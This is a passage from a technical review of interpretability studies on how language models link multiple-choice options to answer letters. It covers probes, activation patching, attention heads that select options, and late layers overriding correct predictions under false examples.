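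Consistency shows whether a model links letters to options, but not how. Later studies suggest that several models first represent the correct option's position in the list, and only then its letter. The evidence for this order comes almost entirely from questions that the models answered correctly.

### A score after every option

Wong and colleagues studied two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B with 28 layers and Qwen3 8B with 36. They mainly used 2,365 four-option school science questions from ARC-Easy. They also used 100 questions that require no knowledge, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" To answer this example, the model only has to find the letter for the colour named in the question.

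They trained their per-option probe, which reads the residual stream at the line break after each option, on 90% of the ARC-Easy questions. On the rest, its accuracy was low in early layers, rose through the middle of the network and stayed high to the end. They then applied the probe to the colour questions without retraining it. From layer 12 onwards in Llama and layer 20 onwards in Qwen, its AUROC was 1.0, and the correct colour had the highest score on every question.

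A probe that had only learned how correct science answers are worded could not have done this. But the correct colour is the only one of the four that appears in the question, so a probe that measures how closely each option matches the question would also be perfect. Wong and colleagues trained on ARC-Easy to reduce this risk, because shared words are a less reliable clue to the answer there. A probe could still benefit from measuring how closely each option relates to the question more broadly, since the right answer to a science question is often more closely related to it than the wrong ones. The model itself may choose this way on easy questions.

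The models also appear to store information about earlier options. Wong and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to the states at the letter tokens of the colour questions. The states grouped by position in the list. In middle layers, each group divided further according to whether the preceding option was correct, so the state at "(D)" depended on whether the third option was correct. A model with this information could select the correct option as soon as it reached the end of the list.

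### Position first, letter later

Wong and colleagues looked for the winning option by training four-way probes at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of the answer prefix, which ends in "(". The probe at the line break could identify the correct option in middle layers, before the model had processed the prefix. Probe accuracy at the prefix tokens stayed low until late layers, then rose sharply.

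These results don't yet show whether a probe reads the place or the letter, which is what the letter-permutation test is for. With the letters reassigned, the planet question might list its options like this:

```
(B) Jupiter
(D) Mars
(A) Mercury
(C) Venus
```

A probe that had learned to read the place would still give its third answer. This is right if the target is the position of Mercury, but wrong if the target is its letter, because the third answer originally stood for C. If all 24 ways of assigning the letters are equally likely, the two targets coincide in a quarter of the prompts. In the other three quarters, the probe's answer can match only one of them, so its two accuracies obey

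$$\text{acc}_{\text{position}} + \text{acc}_{\text{letter}} \;\le\; 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4} = 1.25$$

A perfect reader of positions scores 100% on position and 25% on letters, and a perfect reader of letters does the reverse.

Both models showed a clear switch from position to letter. At the last line break, the probe remained accurate for position in middle layers, but its accuracy for the letter collapsed at every layer. Near the point where the models answer, its accuracy for the letter approached the maximum in late layers, and its accuracy for position collapsed. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models choose an option by its content right after reading the options and attach the letter later, while processing the answer prefix.

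The test shows whether each probe used position or letter, but it doesn't show that the other feature was absent from the activations. Wong and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary prompts, where position and letter always agree, so each probe could rely on whichever was easier to read. At the last line break, the activations might also encode the correct letter along directions to which the probe gave little weight. All four letters have appeared by then, so the model could already have identified the right one. A new probe, trained on permuted prompts with the letter as its label, would show whether the model has done so.

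It is also unclear whether the four-way probe finds the model's choice or the correct option, because Wong and colleagues describe its target both ways, as they do for the per-option probe. The two labels agree on most questions. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measured accuracies of 73 to 93% on ARC-Easy for three other models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The overall pattern would therefore look much the same with either label. Only results on the questions the model gets wrong could distinguish the two, and Wong and colleagues don't report those separately.

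### Which of these signals change the output

Wong and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the models use what the probes read. They made two kinds of corrupted prompt. In one, the correct option and another option swapped letters, and in the other, they swapped texts. The researchers then took the states at the line breaks after these two options in the clean run and inserted them into the corrupted run. They either matched the options by content, so that Mercury's state went to Mercury's line, or by letter, so that the state from line C went to the line that now had the letter C. They patched either the component along the per-option probe's direction or the full vector. The table gives the faithfulness, where 1 means that the patch fully restored the logit of the clean answer:

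| Swapped in the prompt | Options matched by | Llama, direction | Llama, full vector | Qwen, direction | Qwen, full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Texts | Content | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Texts | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Along the probe direction, patches worked only when the options were matched by letter. With swapped letters, faithfulness in Llama was 0.870 for matching by letter and −0.01 for matching by content. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the correctness signal is coupled to the letter, but a signal that contains no letter would produce the same result. Suppose Mercury always has a value of +2 along this direction and Jupiter −2. In the clean prompt, Mercury is C and Jupiter is A, and in the corrupted prompt these letters are swapped. Matching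 by content replaces each value with an identical one, so nothing changes. Matching by letter gives +2 to Jupiter's line, which is now C, and −2 to Mercury's. The model then treats Jupiter as correct and outputs C, the letter that the faithfulness score tracks.

On this reading, the experiment shows that the models use the mark for a correct option. Changing that mark along a single direction recovers 87% of the logit difference in Llama and 45% in Qwen.

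The full vectors contain more than this mark. When the letters are swapped and the options are matched by content, the patch replaces the state after Mercury with the state at the same place in a prompt where only the letters differ. Mercury is correct in both prompts, yet the patch still restores the clean letter completely in Llama (1.02) and by about three quarters in Qwen (0.76). The state after an option must therefore contain information about that option's letter, and later layers must use it. This is consistent with the model choosing a letter late, if it stores each option together with its letter early on and retrieves the chosen option's letter only when it has to answer.

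When the texts are swapped and the options are matched by letter, the table shows a faithfulness of only 0.18 in Llama, against 0.91 in Qwen. The low Llama score is hard to explain, because the full vector is inserted into a line with the same letter in the same place. Wong and colleagues suggest that in Llama the inserted vector clashes with the surrounding text.

Wong and colleagues also patched the subspace of the four-way probe. This had almost no effect at the last line break, where the probe could read the winner's position, but a strong effect at the final "(". Some values there were above 1, meaning that the clean letter got a higher logit than in the clean run. So they haven't shown that the early signal of the winner controls the output. It could be a by-product that no later layer uses. It could also be one of several copies. The states after the individual options still contain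 the corrupted run's evaluations, and heads at the answer position may read those directly. Patching the winner and the individual options together would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

The strong effect at "(" is less surprising, because in the last layers the state at this token has to favour one letter over the others. A probe that reads the letter there will tend to overlap with the directions the output layer uses. Mueller and colleagues note that swapping the full vector at the last token of the last layer must succeed.

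### Order indices

Mueller and colleagues tested the two steps as an explicit hypothesis in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the causes of a model's behaviour. For its two multiple-choice tasks, they assumed a simple algorithm with two variables. The first, the order index, is the position of the correct answer, from 1 to 4. The second is the letter that the model finds at that position.

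If a model follows this algorithm, copying one variable from another prompt should have a predictable effect. In the original planet prompt, Mercury is the third option and has the letter C. In a second prompt, Mercury is the first option and has the letter Q. Copying the order index from the second prompt into the original should make the model output A, the letter of the original prompt's first option. Copying the letter should make it output Q. If the copied activations contain neither variable, the output should remain C.

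To find activations that behave this way, Mueller and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace of the residual stream (here 16 dimensions for the index) such that swapping its contents between two runs produces the predicted output. On ARC-Easy, swapping the order index at the best layer gave the predicted letter in 88% of cases for Gemma 2 2B and 84% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 74% and 72% for swapping the full vector. On a colour-copying task, swapping the learned subspace gave the predicted output in 91 to 100% of cases across three models. For Gemma, the method could isolate the index at the letter token of the correct option in middle layers and then at the last token of the prompt.

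These results come from changing the model's output, and they support the order of events that Wong and colleagues propose. Mueller and colleagues tested only the letter token and the last token, so it remains unclear whether the line break after the last option plays a part. The training also helps the search a great deal, because it looks for any subspace that produces the outputs the hypothesis predicts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition built on *MIB*, nonlinear methods located the benchmark's variables substantially better than linear ones. This may be because a linear subspace captures only part of such variables, but more flexible methods also have more ways to steer the output.

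Position may be less reliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters lists of pairs such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. They swapped the state at the last token between prompts so that different ways of finding the answer would give different names or foods. With 20 pairs, the models relied on position at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of their behaviour. Many of the other outputs came from neighbouring pairs.

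The models made up for this in two ways. They looked for the word from the question and retrieved what was bound to it, and they used a direct pointer to the answer. The first method works only if the queried word comes before its partner, because the partner's state must contain that word. In a multiple-choice prompt, "(C)" comes before "Mercury", so the state at "(C)" can't contain the planet's name. To find the letter for Mercury, a model must therefore use the position, a pointer, or a later token such as the line break, whose state can contain both.

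With four options, position is probably reliable enough, since the evidence for it is strongest in short lists. With ten or more, binding errors would probably be more frequent in the middle of the list and fall on letters next to the correct one. This is a prediction, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test multiple-choice letters.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, offer a different account of how a model keeps pairs together. Their prompts state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and ask for Bob's city. They propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same tag, called a binding ID. If $f_E(e)$ represents a person, $f_A(a)$ a country and $k$ the number of the pair, the states at the two words are

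$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The model answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country whose tag matches his. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags of the two pairs by averaging over many prompts, then added it to one country's state and subtracted it from the other's. This swapped the tags without changing the countries. In a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, as expected if Alice was now bound to Thailand. Swapping the people's tags as well brought accuracy back to 97–99%. Using random vectors instead hardly affected the answers.

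When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position signals so that the two people or the two countries traded places, the model's answers changed little, so a binding ID need not be a position. If models use binding IDs for multiple choice, Mercury and C would share a tag, and a binding error would mean that the tags are too similar or mixed up. It is uncertain whether models treat option letters this way. Feng and Steinhardt also report a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

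### The heads that write the letter

Once a model has chosen an option, some component has to turn that option's position into a letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, were the first to describe such components in a large model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They used six MMLU subjects on which the model did well. Of its thousands of attention heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct positive contributions to the correct letter's logit.

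The most informative of these were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the correct option and raise its logit. They attend to "(C)" and not to "Mercury". Because "Mercury" comes after "(C)", the state at "(C)" can't contain any evaluation of Mercury, so the information about which letter to attend to must come from elsewhere. Lieberum and colleagues traced it to another group of heads, the "content gatherers", which attend from the last token to the end of the correct option's text. The information these heads copy becomes part of the query that the correct-letter heads use to find the letter. Here too, the model uses the option's content before it selects the letter, though the researchers describe this part of their analysis as preliminary.

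Lieberum and colleagues also found that the parts of the queries and keys that distinguish the options fit into three dimensions without any loss of performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did the task poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The index in Chinchilla was therefore partly general and partly tied to the letters A to D.

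Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a similarly small set of heads in open models. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, they replaced the state at the last token with the state from a copy of the question that had the correct option in a different position. Doing this at layer 24 switched the output to the letter of that position, and a single head caused most of the effect. The letter's logit rose mainly later, at layers 26 and 29. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads added noticeable information about the letters. The MLPs raised the logits of all four letters without favouring the correct one.

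The two steps became visible when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. The logit lens first showed some probability on A, B, C and D, which were not labels in the prompt. The model then switched abruptly to the right label, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In another experiment, Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the correct option in the same place and changed only the labels, from letters to numbers. The decisive layer in Olmo was then 29 instead of 24. One explanation they suggest is that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

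This could mislead anyone who uses a lens to look for lost answers. Suppose the letters are permuted, as in the list above, so that Mercury is third but has the letter A. If the model first represents the third position in a form close to C, the lens would show C in middle layers and A at the end. The model would seem to have changed its answer late, although it had represented Mercury throughout and only converted it to its letter later.

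### When a model fails at the format

The clearest recorded binding failures occur in models that generally can't yet handle lettered options. Chinchilla 7B scored 26% on MMLU when Lieberum and colleagues compared the option letters and 32% when they compared the option texts. Guessing would score 25%. The 70B model scored 68% and 65%, respectively. The researchers concluded that the smaller model had some relevant knowledge but couldn't manipulate symbols. As a check, they tested it on questions that only asked which option matched a given word fragment, and it did no better than chance. But scoring by text raised its MMLU accuracy by only six points, which suggests that missing knowledge caused far more of its errors than the letters did.

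Wiegreffe and colleagues built their colour-copying task for the same purpose, and Wong and colleagues later adapted it. All the models they compared could name the colour in free text with 100% accuracy, but some could not reliably pick its letter. The Olmo 7B base model's accuracy at picking the right letter on the colour questions rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, though it still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

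Once a model has learned the format, binding options to letters seems to cause few errors when the content is easy and the letters are ordinary. Gemma 2 2B answered all of Mueller and colleagues' colour questions correctly, but only 59% of the questions in ARC-Challenge. If it bound letters equally well on both, its errors on ARC-Challenge would have another cause. Binding could still become less reliable when the model only slightly prefers one option. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the logits of the four letters were closer together on harder datasets, even for correct answers, so a smaller disturbance would change the output.

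### How to recognise a binding error

None of these experiments identifies an individual wrong answer as a binding error. Wong and colleagues do not analyse errors separately. Mueller and colleagues removed every example that the model got wrong, and mention explaining failures as a possible extension. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only between correctly answered prompts. Their work on weaker models shows that the format can cause errors, but not that the model had selected the right option in any particular case, because a model that can name a colour in free text may fail to select it from a list.

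A direct test would look at wrong outputs on which a probe finds the right position after the last option while the model goes on to produce the wrong letter. It would need permuted letters, since position and letter would otherwise be the same label. With the order B, D, A, C from above, where Mercury is third and its letter is A, the possible results are:

| Place the model selected, according to the probe | Letter in the output | Likely explanation |
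|---|---|---|
| Third | A | Correct answer |
| First | B | The model chose Jupiter and found its letter |
| Third | C | Binding error in which the model used the normal letter for the third place, or a preference for C |
| Third | B | Binding error, a preference for B, or a late change in favour of Jupiter |

The mistake in the third row can't be detected with an ordinary prompt. A model that turns "third" into C without looking at the list always gets the letter right when the options are labeled A to D in order. Binding errors may therefore be rare on standard benchmarks partly because the usual letters make binding unnecessary.

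What the probe can show depends on its training labels. If the researchers train it on the answer key, it may find Mercury from the scores of the individual options even when the model has selected Jupiter. If they take the labels from the model's output letters, they will label every binding error as a wrong selection. They could get better labels from questions on which the model gives both a letter and the full text of an option, and the two agree. Some of these answers would be wrong, so the probe would have to learn which option the model selects rather than which one is correct. The researchers could then apply it to questions on which the text is right and the letter is wrong.

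Reassigning the letters several times while keeping the texts in the same order would help rule out the other explanations. A model that prefers B will keep choosing B, while one that changes late to Jupiter will choose whichever letter Jupiter has been given. A model that converts "third" to C will keep choosing C, just as a model that prefers C would, but it will switch to A when Mercury is moved to first place.

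The causal part of the test would use patching. Suppose the model answers a question correctly under one assignment of letters and wrongly under another, with the options in the same order both times. Copying the order index from the successful run into the failed one should correct a wrong selection, because it replaces "first" with "third". It should have no effect on a binding error, where the index is already "third". However, researchers have so far located the index only in successful runs, and it may take a different form in failed ones.

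Such a study would also need many questions. A model with 93% accuracy makes about 166 errors on the 2,365 ARC-Easy questions. If one in twenty of those errors were a binding error, the study would have about eight cases, too few to tell a real effect from the probe's mistakes.

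## Attention heads that point to the correct option

Lieberum and colleagues found "content gatherer" heads in Chinchilla that attend from the last token to the end of the correct option's text. If such heads select the option, a researcher can ignore the letter the model outputs and check which option one of these heads matches best. Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues do this for 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in the current version of *Listening to the Wise Few*, first posted in 2024. A single head can identify the correct option more often than the model's output does, by up to 27.4 percentage points on HellaSwag and 49.8 on HaluDialogue, a test of choosing the best continuation of a conversation. They conclude that models often select the correct option in their middle layers but lose it before they answer. However, many of the large gains come from models whose letter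 answers are not much better than guesses.

### The query-key score

An attention head's weights depend on how well the query at one token matches the keys at earlier ones. The query-key score is this match between the last token of the prompt, at position $N$, and the newline that ends option $i$, at position $t_i$:

$$S_i = q_N \cdot k_{t_i} = (W_Q h_N) \cdot (W_K h_{t_i})$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's own matrices, and $h$ is the normalised residual stream that enters its layer. The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer. Reading at the newline works well because its state can contain the whole option. The preceding full stop works about as well, but averaging over all the tokens of an option gave poor results. The option's letter, which comes before its text, is almost useless when the prompt contains no worked examples.

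The score leaves out one step of the model's own calculation. Before comparing a query with a key, a model with rotary position encoding (RoPE) splits both vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match then depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content. If the query and the key point the same way in one such pair, the rotation multiplies their product by $\cos(\theta (N - t_i))$, where $\theta$ is the angle per token. With $\theta = 0.1$ and invented scores for the planet question, this gives:

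| Option | Query-key score | Tokens before the end | Factor from rotation | Score with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Jupiter | 1.2 | 17 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| B, Mars | 0.4 | 12 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| C, Mercury | 2.0 | 7 | 0.76 | 1.53 |
| D, Venus | 1.6 | 2 | 0.98 | 1.57 |

Mercury has the highest score without the rotation, but Venus overtakes it when the rotation is applied, only because Venus is nearer to the end of the prompt. A real head has dozens of such pairs with different angles, so the effect is less regular.

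The unrotated score is therefore a comparison that the model never computes when it runs. In the example, the head would attend most to Venus, and its correct score for Mercury would have no effect on the output. A second measure in the paper, based on the head's actual attention weights, suggests that removing the rotation has little effect on accuracy. For LLaMA 2 7B, averaged over four benchmarks and zero to five examples in the prompt, the query-key score was only 0.3 points more accurate than the attention weights, and on HellaSwag it was slightly less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that removing the rotation is critical.

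The score also doesn't remove all information about position, since the states can encode it too. First-layer states can't, because a newline has no context there, so all newlines have the same key and get the same score. Tulchinskii and colleagues report that all 28 first-layer heads of a distilled DeepSeek model pick A, and they interpret this as a preference for the first position. The result probably only shows how their software breaks ties.

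Unlike a linear probe, the score multiplies two states, so it could solve the earlier planet example, where the answer depended on the product of two facts, even if no single state contained that answer. This objection is weaker here than it was for a trained network, because the matrices that form the product belong to the model and the head makes the same comparison, apart from the rotation.

### Choosing one head among a thousand

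Tulchinskii and colleagues took about 10,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU, CosmosQA, HellaSwag and HaluDialogue. They used 500 from each benchmark to find the head with the highest accuracy, and tested that head on the rest. They also wrote a synthetic task that requires no knowledge. The model has to choose the option that corresponds to a given word, such as "optimal", from a list of that word and three unrelated ones.

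Every question has two additional options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never correct and help to distinguish between heads. With four options and a balanced answer key, a head that always picks the last option and a head that guesses at random both score 25%. With six, the first scores 0% and the second about 17%. Heads that were accurate with four options were usually about as accurate with six.

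LLaMA 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so the highest score on 500 questions may be partly due to luck. If every head had a true accuracy of 25%, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and the best of 1,024 independent heads would score about 31%. On the other 9,500 questions it would fall back to 25%, so testing on separate questions removes this inflation. The method uses the answer key only to choose among the 1,024 existing heads, whereas the probes of Park and colleagues had thousands of adjustable weights.

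Using labels to select a head still gives it an advantage over the model's untuned output, because the selected head may just happen to match a benchmark's criterion for a correct answer. This could happen on HaluDialogue, where the paper's sample question asks who is in the film *The Rules of Attraction* and two of the options name actors who appear in it. Heads 20 and 24 in layer 14 of LLaMA 2 7B worked about as well as the heads chosen separately for each benchmark, except on HaluDialogue.

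A ranking called HeadScore removes the answer key from the choice altogether. Let $a_i(x)$ be the attention weight from the last token of prompt $x$ to the newline after option $i$, and let $\hat\imath$ be the option to which the head attends most often across the whole dataset $D$. Then

$$\text{HeadScore} = \left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_i a_i(x)\right)\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\arg\max_i a_i(x) \neq \hat\imath\right]\right)$$

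The first factor is high if the head attends strongly to the newlines that end the options, and the second is high if the option it points to varies across prompts. A head that puts 40% of its attention on these newlines and points to its most common option in 30% of prompts scores $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$. A head that always points to A scores zero.

According to Tulchinskii and colleagues, this ranking recovers the heads that do best on labelled questions in every model they tested. In LLaMA 2 7B, the four most reliable heads were all among its top 20. Since the ranking identifies these heads from their behaviour alone, the effect is unlikely to have been created by searching for heads that match the answer key. However, a head whose attention moved randomly from one newline to another would also rank high, so labelled questions are still needed to check whether a head favours correct options.

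### Typical gains

The largest gains are far from typical. For ten LLaMA models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, six of them base models and four tuned for chat or instructions, the paper's results without examples in the prompt average out as follows, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Mean gain in accuracy | Range over ten models | Mean gain in permutation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.3 | −5.2 to +7.6 | −1.4 |
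| CosmosQA | +9.4 | −2.2 to +28.6 | +8.9 |
| HellaSwag | +10.1 | −0.5 to +27.4 | +12.0 |
| HaluDialogue | +9.5 | −4.3 to +23.5 | +8.8 |

Permutation accuracy counts a question only if the method picks the correct option both in the original order and after the options are reordered. It penalises lucky guesses and fixed preferences. A method that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time in one order, but only 6.25% in both.

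On MMLU, the head was less accurate than the model's output for five of the ten models. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that this is because MMLU tests general knowledge, while their score depends more on how an option's meaning relates to the question. A head that measures this relation could identify a fitting end to a story but not which of four related statements is true. The paper also reports success on a synthetic task in which no words overlap, so the heads do more than match words. *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, a later paper by the same group, uses the score to separate valid from invalid inferences. In *Think, Align, Select*, the score was more accurate at selecting answers after the model had written out its reasoning, perhaps because the written steps supply information that the head needs for its comparison.

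Reordering affects the heads as well as the output. The following table shows how often LLaMA 2 7B and its most reliable head, head 24 in layer 14, found the correct MMLU option, according to where that option stood (in percent):

| Method | Correct option A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, no examples | 73.4 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 28.3 |
| Head, no examples | 30.7 | 58.5 | 33.2 | 14.4 |
| Output, five examples | 41.7 | 53.4 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
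| Head, five examples | 14.3 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 51.9 |

Without examples, the model almost never got questions right when the answer was C, while the head did much better on them. But the head is also strongly biased against D and, with five examples, against A. With examples, the model's output is more evenly spread across the options than the head's.

The abstract also describes these heads as invariant to the option labels. This description is more accurate for LLaMA 3 8B than for LLaMA 2 7B, whose four most reliable heads lost accuracy with other labels. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found something similar in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Four of its heads consistently singled out one option more clearly than most other heads did, whichever labels were used, but the strength of their attention changed with the labels.

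### How much of the gain comes from weak letters

Some of these models may simply handle lettered options badly, as Chinchilla 7B did. A few solved examples in the prompt demonstrate the format. They raise the accuracy of LLaMA 2 7B's output and change the head's lead over it (accuracies in percent):

| Benchmark | Output, no examples | Head, no examples | Output, five examples | Head, five examples |
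|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.7 | 33.6 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| CosmosQA | 31.1 | 41.4 | 54.7 | 61.0 |
| HellaSwag | 26.5 | 33.0 | 34.6 | 42.3 |
| HaluDialogue | 21.1 | 37.1 | 35.6 | 42.8 |

The lead disappears on MMLU with two examples and does not return. It shrinks from 10 to 6 points on CosmosQA and from 16 to 7 on HaluDialogue, but grows slightly on HellaSwag. Examples therefore account for all of the gain on MMLU and some of it on CosmosQA and HaluDialogue.

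Instruction tuning has a similar effect. The 27.4-point gain on HellaSwag comes from the base version of LLaMA 3 8B, whose output scored 33.5%. The instruction-tuned version's output scored 67.4%, and its head scored only 5.1 points higher. The gap can still be large in a model that can evidently use the letters. The base version of LLaMA 3 70B answered 82.5% of HellaSwag questions correctly, but on HaluDialogue its output scored 44.3% and its best head 67.8%. The ambiguity of HaluDialogue may explain part of this difference, because the benchmark's labels were used to choose the head but not to produce the output.

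Scoring each option's text by its probability after the question, without any letters, is a harder test of whether the answer is missing from the output. Tulchinskii and colleagues did this with four options, apparently for LLaMA 2 7B. Without examples in the prompt, text scoring reached 52% on HellaSwag, against 38% for the head, and it was 2 to 3 points ahead on the other three benchmarks. So the model's token probabilities identified the correct option at least as well as the head did, even though its letter answers did not. Armstrong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their baseline scored option texts while newer models did much better with letters. In both cases, comparing an internal method with the weaker output format exaggerates how much information the output lacks.

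The two extra options lower the baseline too. Tulchinskii and colleagues say they are the main reason their models score below the published results. They took the options from *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), where all the models chose them for only a tiny share of questions. LLaMA 2 7B may have chosen them more often on HaluDialogue. It scored 21.1%, below the 25% it would have scored by always answering A. If its answers among the first four options were no better than guesses, it must have chosen the other two for about 16% of questions.

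The additional options could also lower accuracy even when the model doesn't choose them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that replacing the last MMLU option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy, although even a model with 52 billion parameters was biased against choosing it. But "none of the above" was sometimes the correct answer in that test, so avoiding it directly caused errors. Running every model with and without the additional options, and comparing how much the accuracy of its output and of its head changes, would show how much the options contribute to the gains.

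Fine-tuning experiments give the best evidence that a head can select the correct option when the model outputs the wrong letter. Tulchinskii and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on each benchmark and tested it on new questions. Without examples in the prompt, the head no longer outperformed the output on MMLU, CosmosQA or HaluDialogue. On HaluDialogue, the output scored 92.3% and the head 90.5%. With one solved example in the prompt, the output fell to 47.4%, but the head still scored 85.8%. The example evidently disrupted the model's ability to turn the selected option into a letter much more than it disrupted the selection.

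### Whether later layers lose the answer

Tulchinskii and colleagues call these heads "select-and-copy" heads because they attend to an option and copy information from it to the last token. To test whether the model's answers depend on them, the researchers set the outputs of the ten best heads to zero in LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. Accuracy fell to near chance on most benchmarks, and sometimes below it. As a control, the researchers removed ten random heads from the same middle layers, which makes it unlikely that just any damage to those layers would have the same effect.

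The ablation shows that the models need these heads for many of their correct answers, which the accuracy figures can't show. Wiegreffe and colleagues had likewise traced the prediction of the letter to attention in a few middle layers. But the ablation removes ten heads together, while the gains come from reading one. Setting the heads to zero may also remove a constant contribution that later layers rely on, and it tests their actual attention, including the rotation. Most importantly, the drop in accuracy comes from questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly, so it doesn't explain why the output is wrong on a question where the head is right.

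For one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the paper counts such questions directly. These results are without examples, in percent:

| Benchmark | Both right | Only head right | Only output right | Both wrong | Model's errors that the head corrects | Correct answers that the head spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.1 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 9.0 |
| CosmosQA | 79.3 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 47.7 | 3.2 |
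| HellaSwag | 76.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 32.7 | 6.4 |
| HaluDialogue | 48.1 | 15.1 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 11.8 |

(The reported significance tests fit 10,000 questions rather than 9,500, so the counts may include the 500 used to choose the head. They are too few to change the picture much.)

The head does more than copy the output with random errors. Randomly changing 9% of the MMLU answers would spoil 9% of the correct ones and correct only 3% of the errors, whereas the head corrects 24%. Over all four benchmarks, it corrects 1.84 answers for each one it spoils. On HellaSwag, the difference between the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

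If the output's probabilities were well calibrated, the head also couldn't achieve this ratio by picking the output's second choice on uncertain questions, because the first choice would be right more often and switching would spoil more answers than it corrected. But a preference for certain letters makes the output badly calibrated, and subtracting that preference might correct some of the errors that the head corrects. The comparison with PriDe, which subtracts the preference, can't settle this because the two extra options disrupted PriDe. On HaluDialogue, PriDe reduced LLaMA 2 7B's accuracy to 3.0% when the prompt had no examples.

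Even when the head is right and the output is wrong, the model may not have settled on an answer that later layers then discarded. The output depends on many heads. If one of them favours Mercury and several others favour Jupiter, the model can answer A without any later layer reversing a decision. Tulchinskii and colleagues' count by layer suggests this, since the later heads mostly fail to agree on an option when the model answers wrongly. If so, choosing the best head in advance means finding the most reliable one among heads that disagree.

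Repeating the ablation on questions where the head points to the correct option but the model answers incorrectly would test more directly whether the head's signal had any influence on the output.

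## Correct intermediate preferences overridden in late layers

The best-known evidence that late layers can override a correct preference comes from prompts with misleading examples, which give those layers a wrong answer to copy. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary multiple-choice prompts, which contain no such examples.

### False examples and the critical layer

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, then a new text to label. In one condition, all the labels were correct. In another, the researchers permuted them so that, for example, every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, increasingly chose the specific false label that the examples suggested, so it was copying their pattern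 and not just making random errors.

The researchers read each layer with the logit lens and measured calibrated accuracy. With two labels, a prediction counts as correct if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. If the median for "negative" is 30%, a prediction that gives "negative" 35% for a negative review counts as correct, even though "positive" is still more probable. This removes the effect of any constant preference for one label.

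In early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false examples. It then diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, where the gap between the two conditions first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the 14 datasets. From there on, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. Removing the layers after layer 16 therefore improved GPT-J's answers to prompts with false examples. The table gives average calibrated accuracies for three models, in percent:

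| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers removed | False labels, late attention removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

For GPT-J, the gain of 10.3 points means that layer 16 was right and the output wrong on at least 10.3% of the texts. The gain is much smaller in GPT2-XL, and in GPT-NeoX it is within the standard error of about 1.5 points. Even in GPT-J, late layers cause only part of the drop in accuracy from false examples. At layer 16, accuracy was already 16 points lower than with correct examples, more than half of the final gap of 28 points.

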